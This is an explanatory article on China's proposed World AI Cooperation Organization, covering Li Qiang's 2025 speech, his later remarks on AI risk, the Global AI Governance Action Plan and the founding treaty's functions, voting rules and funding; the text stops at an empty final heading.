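# Li Qiang's proposal for a World AI Cooperation Organization

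## Li Qiang's speech in Shanghai, July 2025

China's premier, Li Qiang, proposed the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO), an intergovernmental body, in a speech in Shanghai on 26 July 2025. A year later, 29 states agreed by treaty to found it. Its stated purpose is to help governments work together on artificial intelligence, to spread the technology to poorer countries and to bring national rules and standards closer together.

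Li has been premier since March 2023. The premier heads the State Council, China's cabinet, and directs the ministries that carry out policy. The Communist Party's leadership, above all Xi Jinping, sets the main lines of that policy. Xi is the party's general secretary, the country's president and chairman of the commission that commands the armed forces. A Bloomberg story on the speech, republished by Parwaz Radio as *China’s Premier takes aim at AI ‘Monopoly’ as US effort quickens* (2025), called Li "Beijing's No. 2 official". Li was therefore announcing a decision of the Chinese state, which his colleagues trace back to Xi, although most foreign coverage attaches Li's name to the proposal. A year later Xi took over the conference keynote himself, according to DigiChina's *Forum*, a Stanford University collection of specialists' comments.

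Li gave the speech at the World Artificial Intelligence Conference (WAIC), which several national ministries founded in 2018, according to Sixth Tone's *China-Proposed Global AI Organization Launched at WAIC*. He was the party secretary of Shanghai, the city's most powerful official, when the conference began, and he had also opened the 2024 edition. WAIC is a trade fair with a diplomatic meeting attached, and its full title in 2025 was the World AI Conference and High-Level Meeting on Global AI Governance. According to the Chinese news report *共绘全球人工智能发展蓝图* (Huanqiu, 2025; roughly, "drawing the blueprint of global AI development together"), more than 800 companies showed over 3,000 exhibits. The report lists ten official hosts, with the foreign ministry first, ahead of the ministries for science and industry.

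Much of what Li said was already in the Global AI Governance Initiative (the 2023 Initiative), a short statement of principles that Xi put forward in October 2023. It called on countries to put equal emphasis on development and security, according to *China issues action plan for global AI governance* (Zhang and Chen, 2025) in the state-run Global Times. It also stated that every country has an equal right to develop and use AI, opposed "exclusive groups" and technological monopolies, and supported talks within the United Nations on an international institution to govern AI.

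When Li spoke, governments already had other forums for discussing AI. Fifteen founding members, including the United States and the European Union, had set up the Global Partnership on Artificial Intelligence (GPAI) in 2020. Its members say they share a commitment to democratic values and human rights, and China does not belong to it. Britain had hosted the first in a series of AI safety summits at Bletchley Park in November 2023. There and at later summits in Seoul and Paris, governments and companies discussed the risks of advanced AI and issued non-binding declarations. United Nations member states had agreed in September 2024 to create a scientific panel on AI and a regular global dialogue on governing it, and they were still negotiating the terms in July 2025.

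### What Li said

The closest thing to an official English text of the speech is *Chinese premier calls for early formation of global AI governance framework* (2025), distributed by Xinhua, the state news agency. It is a readout, a summary mostly in indirect speech, which is how Beijing usually releases a leader's remarks. Foreign reporters recorded much that Xinhua left out of its English version, including every remark that sounds aimed at Washington.

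Li began by saying that language models, "multimodal" models (which handle images and sound as well as text) and embodied AI (which acts through robots and other machines) were all advancing quickly, and that AI had become a new engine of economic growth. He then turned to the dangers. Cao (2025), in *China proposes global cooperation body on AI*, a report for the state-run China Daily, writes that he named machine hallucinations (false statements that a model presents as fact), deepfakes and "AI proliferation", a phrase Cao does not explain. Bloomberg reported that Li also warned of widespread job losses and economic upheaval. These warnings are less well supported than the others, because Bloomberg only paraphrases them and they do not appear in the Xinhua readout or Cao's report.

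Li concluded from these risks that societies urgently needed more agreement on how to balance development and security. The Chinese word for security, *anquan*, also means safety, so it can cover a malfunctioning model as well as a hostile state. Li did not say where the balance should lie or who should decide it. He added that AI must remain a tool under human control and should become "an international public good" that benefits all of humanity.

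To bring that about, he made three suggestions, which CGTN's *Premier Li Qiang* (2025) lists as universal and inclusive access, collaborative innovation and common governance. They are vague on their own but make more sense alongside the complaints that the foreign reporters recorded, since each answers one of them fairly closely.

Li presented wider access as the answer to the concentration of AI in few hands. In Bloomberg's translation, he said that key resources and capabilities were held by "a few countries and a few enterprises", and that AI would become an "exclusive game" for them if the world turned to technological monopoly, controls and restrictions. *China urges global consensus on balancing AI development, security* (2025), in the Pakistani newspaper Dawn, translates the latter phrase as "the preserve of a few countries and a few enterprises", so both versions appear in the coverage.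 According to the Reuters story that Dawn printed the day after the speech, Li called for all countries and companies to have equal rights to use AI. He said China would share its experience and "technological products", especially with the Global South, the developing countries of Asia, Africa and Latin America. He described the purpose as capacity building, which means training, equipment and technical help that let a country develop and use AI itself.

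Along with his suggestion about innovation, Li described an "insufficient supply of computing power and chips" and restrictions on the exchange of talent as bottlenecks. He offered to conduct joint technical research with other countries and to be more open with China's open-source technology, software that its makers publish for others to run and modify. According to Cao's report, the offer covered progress in hardware as well as software.

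Li did not name the United States, but Reuters wrote that he "appeared to refer" to its export controls. For several years Washington had restricted sales to China of the most advanced AI chips, such as Nvidia's, and of the machines that make them, on the ground that they could strengthen China's military. Reuters was very likely right, since no other government's controls mattered nearly as much to Chinese AI companies, and Beijing was already using "monopoly" and "exclusive groups" to describe American policy in 2023. The general wording also helped Li appeal to the countries he was courting. They had no chip industry and faced no sanctions, but they could make the same complaint about the price and scarcity of computing power.

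Li's last suggestion, joint governance, was a response to fragmentation. "Overall global AI governance is still fragmented," he said in the Reuters translation, and countries differed greatly in their regulatory concepts and institutional rules. He wanted a global framework with broad consensus "as soon as possible", and said China was willing to offer "more Chinese solutions". In these accounts, he did not say what the framework should require of companies or states, or how anyone would check compliance.

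### The organization: Li's sentence and the officials' explanation

The readout includes one sentence from Li about WAICO, which says that the Chinese government proposes creating a global AI cooperation organization. The sentence does not include a purpose, a location or an invitation. Bloomberg adds that countries could use the body to share insights and talent, but does not make clear whether Li said this or the reporters inferred it. The English name was also unsettled. Xinhua wrote "global AI cooperation organization" in lower case, while Bloomberg gave "World AI Cooperation Organisation" as a loose translation of the Chinese.

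Some of the coverage turned the proposal into an accomplished fact. Sobhan (2025), in *China calls for global 'consensus' on AI regulation*, a report for the German broadcaster DW, has Li announcing "the creation of a Chinese-led body", and the earlier of Dawn's two stories has him announcing its "establishment". Nothing existed yet. Nor does "Chinese-led" come from Li, though it was a reasonable guess about a body that China had thought up and hoped to house. (The conference did launch something that day, a Global AI Innovation and Governance Center, which is a different institution.)

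The provisional headquarters in Shanghai is harder to attribute. A caption in CGTN's *Chinese Premier Li Qiang calls on countries to coordinate AI governance* (2025) includes it in Li's speech, but neither the Xinhua readout nor CGTN's longer article mentions it. Reuters credited it to Ma Zhaoxu, a vice foreign minister, who spoke the same day to a roundtable with representatives of more than 30 countries, including Russia, South Africa, Qatar, South Korea and Germany. Xinhua's *Chinese government proposes creation of global AI cooperation organization* (2025) credits it to unnamed "sources involved in the matter" and says China was only "tentatively considering" the city. The caption writer most probably combined two announcements. It is safest to say that Chinese officials named Shanghai as the likely headquarters on the day of the speech.

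In *Vice Foreign Minister Ma Zhaoxu Attends High-Level Meeting on Global AI Governance* (2025), published by China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, Ma welcomes "all countries" to take part in the preparatory work for the organization. He also credits Xi's 2023 Initiative with "charting the course" for global AI governance and promises that China will support the United Nations "in playing the core role".

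For the purpose of the new body one has to go to Xinhua's unnamed sources. They were probably from the foreign ministry or close to it, since Cao (2025), in *Nation helps to boost AI development, governance*, puts nearly the same sentences in Ma's mouth. The explanation is fullest in Chinese, in a copy that China Daily posted online as NetEase's *中国政府倡议成立!初步考虑总部设在上海* ("The Chinese government proposes its creation! Headquarters provisionally in Shanghai"). It sets out three goals:

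- **Cooperation on innovation.** WAICO would be a platform for matching supply with demand, and would break down barriers to the movement of "factors of production" between countries. In economics these are the inputs to making anything, such as labour, capital and equipment.
- **Development.** Through WAICO, China would carry on with a UN General Assembly resolution on capacity building and with a plan of its own from 2024 on the same subject, so that developing countries benefit equally from AI.
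- **Governance.** Members would align their development strategies, rules and technical standards, and gradually arrive at a global framework and common standards, with full respect for the differences between countries' policies.

The Chinese version has a line about matching supply with demand and breaking down barriers. The English dispatch omits it and refers instead to a platform to "deepen cooperation on innovation". The omitted line is the most concrete part of the explanation. It describes something like a marketplace, where countries that need AI systems meet countries that offer them, and China would be the largest supplier. The barriers presumably include export controls on chips, although the text does not name them.

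The English version also omits a passage on principles. The passage commits China to respect for sovereignty and equal treatment, and calls WAICO a "useful supplement" to the UN's work, with the UN remaining the main channel for governing AI. This was a change from 2023, when Xi's text supported talks within the UN framework on an international institution. Now China was proposing one itself and describing it as an addition to the UN. The two positions are compatible on paper, but how compatible they are in practice depends on what the new body does, which nobody outside the Chinese government could have known in July 2025.

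The governance goal is also difficult because common standards are useful for making countries do the same thing, while full respect for differences in policy lets them keep doing different things. An organization can have both if its standards are voluntary or cover technical matters on which governments have no strong views. It could hardly respect those differences fully and also bind its members on a contested question, such as how a state may use AI on its own citizens.

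Neither Li nor the officials said how WAICO would work. They gave no list of members and no conditions for joining, beyond a welcome in the Chinese text for countries with "sincerity" and willingness. They did not say who would pay for it, whether each state would have one vote, whether China would hold a special position as host, or whether companies could take part. They also did not say whether it could make binding rules, inspect anything or settle disputes, and they gave no date for its founding. Xinhua's sources said only that China stood ready to discuss "relevant arrangements" with interested countries. The 13-point Global AI Governance Action Plan, which the foreign ministry released at the conference the same day, is a separate document and not a charter for WAICO.

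### The American plan of three days before

The two governments were already moving apart when the Trump administration published its own strategy, *America's AI Action Plan*, on 23 July 2025, three days before Li's speech. The Reuters story, which a contributor copied to the Effective Altruism Forum under the title *China proposes new global AI cooperation organisation*, opens with China "positioning itself as an alternative to the U.S.", in Reuters's words rather than Li's. The speech was not simply a reply to the American document, since three days is too short to draft a 13-point plan and get the Chinese bureaucracy to approve a new international organization.

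The two governments differed most plainly on who should have the technology. The White House wanted to export much more American AI to allies, keep the country's lead over China and enforce the chip controls more tightly. Li wanted every country to have an equal right to use AI and treated controls as the obstacle. His offer also served China's interests, since sharing "technological products" with the Global South is a way of exporting them. Cao's examples of Chinese AI abroad include a power-grid model in Brazil and a Huawei security system on South Africa's railways, and Bloomberg's reporters saw the products on show at WAIC as part of an effort to set world standards and win a bigger share of the global market. Both governments wanted other countries to build on their systems, but the Americans said so openly and offered theirs to allies, while Li presented China's as a public good.

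China and the United States were further apart on rules. President Donald Trump promised to "remove red tape and onerous regulation" that might hold back private companies, and in the same week signed executive orders to loosen regulation and expand the energy supply for data centres. Li called for an international framework soon. The two countries had already split in February at the Paris summit, where 58 countries, including China, France and India, signed an appeal for "open", "inclusive" and "ethical" AI. The United States warned against "excessive regulation" and refused to sign, as did Britain. But Li did not say what his framework would contain, so the call committed China to very little, and his speech does not show that China would accept international rules that constrained its own companies.

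The American plan also had a section on countering Chinese influence in international governance bodies. Washington therefore already saw such bodies as places to compete for influence when Li proposed a new one, whose initial agenda China would shape. An expert told the American broadcaster CNBC that China wanted "to stick to the multilateral approach" while the United States wanted "to build its own camp", a claim that Zhang and Chen quote in order to rebut. It fairly describes how each side presented itself that week, but it overlooks their agreement on open-source AI. The American plan and Li's speech both encouraged it, and for a similar reason, since a model that anyone may download can become the one that everybody else builds on.

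## What Li Qiang and the Action Plan say about AI safety

Li had talked about the dangers of AI well before he proposed WAICO. His most quoted remark dates from 16 January 2024, when he spoke at the World Economic Forum, the yearly meeting of business and political leaders in Davos, Switzerland. He said that AI development needed "a red line that must not be crossed", according to the Pakistani newspaper Business Recorder. He also said that humans must control machines and not the reverse, according to *China Premier Says Humans Must Control Machines in AI Development* (2024) in the Chinese business magazine Caixin. He does not explain in either report where the red line is.

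Li almost certainly made the red line remark in answer to a question, although Business Recorder places it in his speech. The prepared text, Li's *Davos 2024* (2024), mentions AI once, in a list of technologies that China was adopting faster. The readout from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs (2024) records that Klaus Schwab, the Forum's founder, asked Li about AI governance after the address. It gives a milder part of his answer, about "good AI with good governance", but omits the red line. Whiting (2024), in *From Sam Altman to António Guterres*, a collection of quotations from the meeting, includes another part, in which Li calls AI "a double-edged sword" that poses risks to security and ethics. The closest he has come to setting a limit on AI was therefore a reply in conversation. The official accounts of his main speeches on AI since then do not contain the phrase "red line" either.

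### Li's warnings from 2024 to 2026

Li listed more concerns when he opened WAIC on 4 July 2024, six months after Davos. China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Li Qiang Attends and Addresses the Opening Ceremony* (2024) reports that he named new challenges in law, security, employment and ethics. He wanted AI to be "safe, reliable, and controllable", and to that end asked for "an international mechanism with universal participation", which in hindsight looks like an early version of WAICO. *No country can stay out of risks brought by AI* (2024), from the Turkish newspaper Yeni Şafak, quotes him as saying that the risks were common to all. In the same speech he complained that about 2.5 billion people were still offline and that many developing countries had gained nothing from AI.

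He spoke differently at summits with developing countries. On 6 and 7 July 2025, less than three weeks before he proposed WAICO, he addressed the BRICS group of large emerging economies in Rio de Janeiro. According to Xinhua's *Chinese premier calls for commitment to building open world economy* (2025), he wanted AI to "empower all industries and benefit every household" and promised 200 training programmes in AI and the digital economy over five years. The risks he emphasised concerned the climate, the environment and health. His emphasis was similar at the G20 summit in Johannesburg that November, where he warned that new technology might create inequalities and development gaps, and invited more countries to join WAICO, which had no treaty yet. The Chinese foreign ministry's *Li Qiang Attends the Second and Third Sessions of the 20th G20* (2025) reports that he urged caution about military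 uses of critical minerals, but it contains no such warning about AI.

At home, Li treats AI mostly as an economic matter. On 11 February 2026 he led a State Council study session on AI. Xinhua's *Chinese premier calls for comprehensive push in AI innovation, application* (2026) reports that he called for large-scale commercial use and, near the end of a long list, for better laws, standards and ethical guidelines. Three weeks later he delivered the *Report on the Work of the Government* (2026), the premier's annual statement of priorities to the national legislature. It discusses "AI Plus", the state's programme for putting AI into every industry, at length and has one sentence on AI governance: "Steps will be taken to improve AI governance." A separate chapter on preventing risks covers the property market, local government debt, banks, floods and food safety, but not AI.

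Jobs are a partial exception. MLex's *China pledges to harness AI for job creation in 2026 policy agenda* (2026) reported that Li pledged to deal with the employment problems AI brings. In the English text of the report, the pledge is less direct and refers to measures to help people find work "through better adaptation to the development of AI technologies".

Li gave his strongest warning on 24 June 2026 at the World Economic Forum's summer meeting in Dalian, China. In the ministry's full text, *Address by H.E. Li Qiang Premier of the State Council* (2026), he said that AI had made innovation far more efficient, "but the risks of losing control and ethical lapses are also mounting", and that without governance to match, "the fallout could be severe". Xinhua's *(Summer Davos) China to continue to participate in global governance on AI* (2026) has "technological runaway" where the ministry's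 text has "losing control".

Li does mention loss of control, but his meaning is less clear. Researchers in AI safety use the term for a system that acts against its operators' wishes and that they can no longer correct or shut down. Li may have meant this, or he may have meant that technology in general was changing too fast for the authorities, since he began by saying that technology had never advanced so fast and that "the risk of uncontrollability" was rising. He called for better rules and more effective regulation, which fits either meaning. *China premier urges AI governance to avoid losing control*, in Hong Kong's The Standard, took him to mean that slow governments might lose control of the technology. The article also mentions bioweapons and cyberattacks, but the reporter added these as background.

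At the World Internet Conference in Wuzhen on 3 November 2026, Li returned to the older theme of people and machines. He said that technology should expand people's abilities and choices and should not "make humans subordinate" to it, according to Xinhua's *Chinese premier calls for people-centered internet development amid AI advances* (2026). He also opposed a "digital iron curtain", a new phrase for his complaint about technology restrictions. On 16 November, before the leaders of the Association of Southeast Asian Nations (ASEAN), he again focused on growth. Xinhua's brief dispatch *Urgent* (2026) mentions no risks and reports that he offered "AI plus" cooperation as an engine for the regional economy.

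Li's warnings depend a good deal on where he is speaking. He talks about control and ethics at international conferences on technology and business, about access and training to governments that want the technology, and mainly about industry to his own legislature. Part of this variation comes from differences between readouts, but it is too regular to come only from them. Li consistently describes AI as something that should serve people and uses its risks to argue for more international cooperation. He does not propose slowing development, banning a particular use or holding back a model in any of these accounts.

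### The Action Plan's thirteen points

The Action Plan has more detail than any of the speeches. Its official English text, China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Global AI Governance Action Plan* (2025), begins by calling AI an international public good that brings both unprecedented opportunities and unprecedented risks. It then lists six principles:

1. AI for good and in the service of humanity
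2. respect for national sovereignty
3. alignment with development goals
4. safety and controllability
5. fairness and inclusiveness
6. open cooperation

The Shanghai Foreign Affairs Office's *Shanghai Declaration on Global AI Governance* (2024), which WAIC issued the previous summer, already aimed to ensure "safety, reliability, controllability and fairness". The opening of the Action Plan lists the same four nouns in the same order.

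The 13 points fall into five groups of very unequal size.

| Subject | Points | Main requests | Who should act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access, infrastructure and use | 1–5, 9 | Data centres, clean power, open-source software, AI in industry and public services | Everyone in general; the public sector as "pacesetters" |
| Data, energy and standards | 6–8 | Shared datasets, efficiency standards, common technical norms | Standards bodies, for point 8 |
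| Safety | 10 | Risk assessment, testing, traceability, sharing of threat information | Nobody in particular |
| The UN and other forums | 11, 13 | Support for the new UN bodies, exchanges between companies and researchers | UN bodies, companies, think tanks |
| Capacity building | 12 | Joint laboratories, training, help with infrastructure | "Leading countries in AI" |

In *Column*, a favourable commentary that Xinhua distributed, Liang (2025) counts these as 13 "concrete actions". "Concrete" is too generous, because most of the sentences begin with "we need to" and the text doesn't define "we", which could mean China, the conference or all governments. None of the points has a deadline or a budget, and the only year in them is 2030, as part of the name of the UN's development agenda.

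A few points are firmer. Point 8 names three existing bodies that write international technical standards: the International Telecommunication Union, the International Organization for Standardization and the International Electrotechnical Commission. Point 11 backs the UN's planned scientific panel and global dialogue. Point 12 comes closest to assigning a duty, since it encourages the leading AI countries to build infrastructure with developing ones, set up joint laboratories and run training. China is one of those leading countries, but the Action Plan does not specify what it will contribute.

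### The safety point

Point 10 of the Action Plan begins by calling for "timely risk assessment" and targeted measures to prevent and respond to the risks it finds, which should lead to a "widely recognized safety governance framework". It then calls for "categorized and tiered management approaches". This normally means sorting AI systems by kind and degree of risk and regulating the riskier ones more strictly, but the plan doesn't define any tiers or give criteria for them. It also calls for a system for testing and evaluating risks, sharing information about safety risks and threats, and emergency response. If governments shared this information, one that discovered a new way of misusing a model might warn the others.

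The rest of the point is about prevention. It covers stricter management of the data developers collect for training, more spending on research, and work on transparency and interpretability (the ability to explain why a model produces a given output). It also covers "traceability management systems" to prevent misuse, but does not specify whether these would label AI-generated content, log who used a service, or both. The point ends with support for open platforms on which countries share good practice.

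Most of these are AI safety policy tools that a regulator in London or Brussels would recognize. However, the Action Plan proposes to "build" a testing system but only to "explore" risk tiers and traceability, the two items most likely to put obligations on companies. Point 10 has nothing specific on loss of control, although "controllability" is one of the six principles. There is no list of dangerous capabilities to test for, such as help with making weapons, and no threshold at which a developer would have to stop. The plan does not mention military AI.

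Safety also appears outside point 10. Point 5 includes technical safety guidelines for open-source communities, and point 9 includes regular safety assessment of the AI that governments use in health care, education and transport. Point 12 lists "mutual recognition platforms for safety assessment" among the things that leading countries might do for poorer ones. Under mutual recognition, one country accepts another's test results instead of repeating the tests. That would save governments without their own laboratories a great deal of work. It would also make exporting easier, since a Chinese model could enter other markets on the basis of tests it had passed at home.

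### One word for safety and security

English speakers usually separate safety, which concerns accidents and unintended harm, from security, which concerns attackers and enemies. The Chinese word *anquan* covers both, so translators have to choose each time. An editorial on the 2024 conference, published in Chinese by Huanqiu, uses *anquan* both in describing what delegates were discussing and, quoting Li, in a phrase about stable supply chains. The English version, China Daily's *AI must be harnessed to serve the greater good* (2024), translates the first as "security". "Safety" would have been just as correct and would have made the conference sound more like the one at Bletchley Park.

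The choice between "safety" and "security" matters more in Li's speech in Dalian. After saying that technology should not become a source of chaos, he said, in the ministry's translation: "This calls for better coordination between development and security". If the last word were "safety", the sentence would mean roughly that AI should not advance faster than people's ability to test and control it. With "security", it echoes a standard phrase in Chinese policy. Li's work report three months earlier has a passage headed "Ensuring both development and security", which is based on "a holistic approach to national security" and deals with grain, energy, local debt and social stability. In that sense, dependence on American chips is an *anquan* problem for AI, and so is a chatbot that spreads criticism of the Communist Party. *Anquan* covers both meanings, so Chinese listeners do not have to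 choose between them, and Li may well have intended both.

The surrounding words often show whether *anquan* means safety or security. In point 10 of the Action Plan, testing and interpretability suggest safety, while the protection of training data suggests security. But "secure development standards", in the same point, could mean rules for keeping attackers out of the software or rules for building models that do no harm. Two governments could agree to cooperate on *anquan* and later find that they meant different things by it.

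### How much weight safety carries

Safety is arguably a real part of the programme. Eight of the 13 points mention safety or security, and point 10 lists methods as well as hopes. Li's language has become more urgent, from a "double-edged sword" in 2024 to "losing control" in 2026. Since August 2023, China's interim measures on generative AI have also required a security assessment for public services that could sway opinion. A government that cared only about growth would probably not have required this. But the assessment is for *anquan*, which can mean either safety or security, and the same measures require AI output to uphold "core socialist values". They are therefore evidence of a wish to control AI, and only partly of concern about accidents.

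The case that safety comes second is stronger. The first four points of the Action Plan, on seizing opportunities, innovation, industry and infrastructure, use the terms "accelerate", "maximize" and "bold experimentation" but never "safety" or "security". The American National Standards Institute's *China Announces Action Plan for Global AI Governance* (2025) lists the plan's priorities as infrastructure, applications, data quality and security, an open ecosystem, sustainability and cooperation. China's next plan, which the National Development and Reform Commission and other departments issued on 17 July 2026, covers eight areas of international cooperation. The announcement, Shanghai Municipal Government's *China to step up global cooperation on AI* (2026), lists data, computing power and open-source development first.

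The number and order of points are limited evidence of the Action Plan's priorities, because countries without data centres have good reason to care more about getting AI than about restraining it, and a document written to attract them will reflect that. A better test is how the plan handles conflicts between the two aims. It has no rule for a government that wants to deploy a system that has failed a safety test, but it does have a principle of respect for national sovereignty, which point 11 repeats together with respect for "developmental differences". The leaders' statement that BRICS adopted in Rio the same month says more explicitly that global governance of AI should mitigate risks but must operate under national regulatory frameworks. On those terms, the government would decide for itself whether to deploy the system.

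Open-source AI raises the same difficulty for China. Once a developer has published a model, nobody can recall it, even if testers later discover a risk. Publication also lets outsiders inspect the model for faults and gives poorer countries cheap access, which is why the Action Plan favours it. Point 5 of the plan suggests some concern about the danger, since it limits the open flow of technology to "non-sensitive" resources, but it does not define what counts as sensitive or say who would judge. In the same Dalian speech in which he warned of losing control, Li said that users around the world had downloaded China's open-source models more than 10 billion times, and he offered the figure as proof that Chinese technology was no threat.

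## How the organization is built: the founding treaty

The Agreement sets out who pays for WAICO and how its members vote, which Chinese officials had left open in July 2025. The published accounts of its articles describe a body for coordination and trade, with no evident power to compel members to act on AI. The Agreement had probably not entered into force by early December 2026. It needs three ratifications, and China, the first state to approve it, did so only on 6 November.

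### From proposal to treaty

Xi took up the proposal about three months after Li made it. On 1 November 2025 he spoke in Gyeongju, South Korea, to the leaders of Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC), a forum of 21 economies around the Pacific. Fudan University's *China Steps Up Preparations for World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization* (2026) reports that he proposed WAICO there as a way to provide "public goods on AI" through cooperation on development strategies, governance rules and technological standards. He also wanted AI to be "beneficial, safe and fair", and the official summary of the treaty later used the same three adjectives.

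On 17 June 2026 the State Council's information office held a press conference on a white paper about global governance. CGTN (2026) reported from the event that China was "accelerating" the establishment of WAICO. Foreign Minister Wang Yi signed the Agreement for China a month later, according to *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement on the Establishment of the World Artificial* (Ministry of Foreign Affairs of China, 2026). Kazakhstan sent a deputy prime minister who is also its minister for AI to the ceremony, and Russia sent Maxim Oreshkin, a deputy chief of staff in the presidential office. António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, attended, but the UN is not a party to the Agreement.

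Less than a year had passed since Li's speech, which is quick for a treaty among 29 states. Konstantinos Magliveras, a professor of international law at the University of the Aegean in Greece, calls WAICO a project "devised and so far executed by one state". The speed of the negotiations fits that description, as does the treaty's content, which follows quite closely what Chinese officials outlined in 2025.

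Xi announced the new organization on 17 July, when he opened WAIC. He called it a response to the Global South and "an important milestone in the history of AI development", according to Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026). It is the first only among treaty-based organizations that deal solely with AI, because GPAI, which has no treaty, had existed since 2020.

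Xi also promised developing countries 5,000 places on AI training courses over five years, according to China Economic Review's *China establishes AI governing body with 29 founding nations* (2026). If China divided them equally among some 130 developing countries, each would get seven or eight places a year, enough to train a small team in a ministry but not a national workforce. China made the offer in its own name, so the places do not depend on WAICO starting work. Xi's other commitments were to improve China's own laws, application standards and ethical guidelines to keep AI "safe, reliable and controllable", words that Li had used at the same conference two years earlier.

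By then Li had almost disappeared from official accounts of how WAICO began. The Fudan University article, from June 2026, begins with Xi's APEC speech and then goes back to Li, who "formally announced" the proposal "on behalf of the Chinese government". CGTN's report from the same day credits the government and does not name Li. Xinhua's story on the launch also leaves him out, and quotes Guterres as calling WAICO a "natural development" of Xi's 2023 Initiative. The proposal had been the state's from the start, so these omissions do not indicate a quarrel between the two men. Some accounts abroad still credit Li with the first proposal, such as *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation* by SESEC, an office that follows Chinese standards policy for Europe's standards bodies.

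### Purposes and functions

According to Magliveras's summary, Article 2 of the Agreement gives WAICO four purposes: to develop and apply AI in a "human-centric" way that makes it available to all; to widen international cooperation in an open and non-discriminatory environment; to narrow the gap in access between countries; and to address the risks of AI collectively while promoting AI that is "safe, secure, ethical and trustworthy".

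Article 3 turns these purposes into six functions:

1. build a platform that matches supply and demand among members
2. strengthen cooperation on capacity building
3. align members' AI strategies, governance rules and technical standards, and share good practice
4. encourage joint research and an open-source ecosystem
5. promote global AI governance and "convergence" with the work of the UN
6. cooperate with other international organizations

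The first three come almost unchanged from the explanation that Chinese officials gave in July 2025, though the matching platform now heads the list. For example, a health ministry might describe the diagnostic software it needs and receive offers from companies in other member states, or WAICO's staff might introduce governments to suppliers.

The treaty lists six functions, which include training and equipment, but none is specific to its purpose concerning risk. The list leaves out testing, emergency response and sharing information about threats, all of which the Action Plan asks for. The closest function is the third, under which members could agree on common rules for testing or exchange their methods. A government that joined WAICO mainly to reduce the dangers of advanced AI would therefore have to persuade the other members to read that function broadly or to set up a special body.

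Article 3 also limits WAICO to civilian AI, a restriction that Magliveras notes is absent from Article 2. This restriction keeps autonomous weapons and military targeting off the agenda, which makes membership easier for states unwilling to discuss their armed forces in Shanghai. The boundary is less clear for general-purpose models, because the same model can help both a hospital and an army, and a standard that members adopt for civilian use will also affect military use.

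WAICO is legally separate from the UN. The foreign ministry describes it as an "independent intergovernmental international organization" that follows the purposes of the UN Charter, and China Economic Review places it outside the UN system. The fifth function is supposed to connect the two. Magliveras thinks this connection could become important because the UN's efforts on AI are weak. The Global Dialogue on AI Governance held its first session in July 2026, but neither it nor the UN's scientific panel can produce binding law, and governments are not discussing a UN treaty. If WAICO wrote usable rules first, he argues, the UN could hardly ignore them when writing its own. That is plausible for technical standards, where an existing text often becomes the starting draft, but less so for contested political questions, because states outside WAICO would have no reason to accept its answers.

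### The Council and its votes

Article 5 gives WAICO two organs, a Council that takes decisions and a Secretariat that carries them out. According to SESEC, the Council may create subsidiary bodies and working groups and admit non-member states and intergovernmental organizations as observers. At its annual plenary session it elects a chairperson "with due regard to equitable geographical distribution". Magliveras finds no details about the chairperson's powers and expects the Council's rules of procedure to provide them. He mentions no permanent seat, veto or extra vote for China as host.

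Article 7 requires a quorum of two-thirds of all members for decisions. The members present must first try to reach consensus. If consensus "cannot be reached after every effort has been exhausted", a proposal passes with the votes of two-thirds of the members present and voting.

With 29 members, two-thirds is 19⅓, so at least 20 must attend. If 20 attend and all vote, two-thirds is 13⅓, so the proposal needs 14 votes. The table applies the same steps to memberships of three, the minimum for WAICO to begin; 37, the number of signatories SESEC lists; and 38, the number Chinese officials gave in November 2026. It assumes each member has one vote and none abstain.

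| Members | Quorum | Votes needed if only a quorum attends | Votes needed if all attend |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 29 | 20 | 14 | 20 |
| 37 | 25 | 17 | 25 |
| 38 | 26 | 18 | 26 |

Magliveras gives lower figures in two cases, 13 votes with 29 members and one vote with three members. Both are too low to reach two-thirds, since 13 votes out of 20 is 65 per cent and one out of two is half.

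A single vote could carry a decision if two of three members attended and one of them abstained. The UN General Assembly does not count a state that abstains as "present and voting", and if WAICO's Council adopts the same practice, the other member's vote would be the only one cast. Abstentions would also reduce the number of votes needed in a larger Council. If 20 of 29 members attended and five abstained, ten of the remaining 15 votes would carry a decision, or about a third of the membership.

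Under these rules China could lose a vote. In a full Council of 38, it would need 12 other members on its side to block a proposal that the rest supported. It could also break the quorum by staying away, but only if 12 others did the same. The formal rules are thus fairly equal, more so than in organizations where votes depend on money, such as the World Bank. They barely address informal influence, though. China proposed the organization and will host it, will probably supply many of its first staff, and has the largest AI industry among the signatories. Small delegations may often go along with a draft that China has prepared, especially when the procedure begins by seeking consensus.

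The high quorum may be a more ordinary problem. Many signatories are poor countries with few AI specialists to send abroad, and a Council of 38 members could not make decisions if 13 were absent.

### Money, joining and leaving

Members pay annual contributions under Article 9, on a scale that the Council sets. The scale is to follow each state's contribution class in the Universal Postal Union (UPU), the UN agency that coordinates international mail. The UPU has ten classes, plus one for the least developed countries, and members in higher classes pay more. The Council may also consider a state's level of development and capacity to pay.

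Magliveras finds it unclear why the drafters chose the postal model. Convenience is one possible reason, since nearly every state already has a UPU class and the members would not have to negotiate a new scale. A system of classes also limits how much more the largest economy pays in compulsory dues than the others, though China could still give extra if the Council agreed.

The Agreement also allows WAICO to accept money from many other sources, including governments, international organizations, companies and individuals. Magliveras presumes that "governments" means those of non-members. The Council must approve each contribution, and none may "prejudice, restrict, distort, or alter" WAICO's purposes or functions. These conditions will matter most for companies. If an AI developer helped to fund the platform on which governments look for AI products, it would have an interest in how the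 platform ranked or presented those products. Such a gift might influence WAICO's advice without altering its stated purposes, so the protection depends on how strictly the Council applies the test.

WAICO may also earn "lawful revenue generated from cooperative projects". Magliveras takes this to mean that it could sell services to members, other states or international organizations. It could then be both a forum for making rules and a business partner. The revenue might reduce its dependence on Chinese money, but it would also give the Secretariat a reason to favour projects that bring in fees.

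Article 10 opens membership to all states and sets no conditions on a country's laws, political system or AI industry. Unlike GPAI, WAICO does not ask members to profess shared values. However, the Council must approve each application. If it uses its ordinary voting rule, a little over a third of the votes would be enough to keep an applicant out.

A member may leave under Article 17 by giving at least a year's written notice, but it must still meet existing obligations, such as unpaid contributions. Because leaving is easy and fairly quick, joining is less risky, but the other members also have little leverage over a state that dislikes a decision.

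### What WAICO can require of its members

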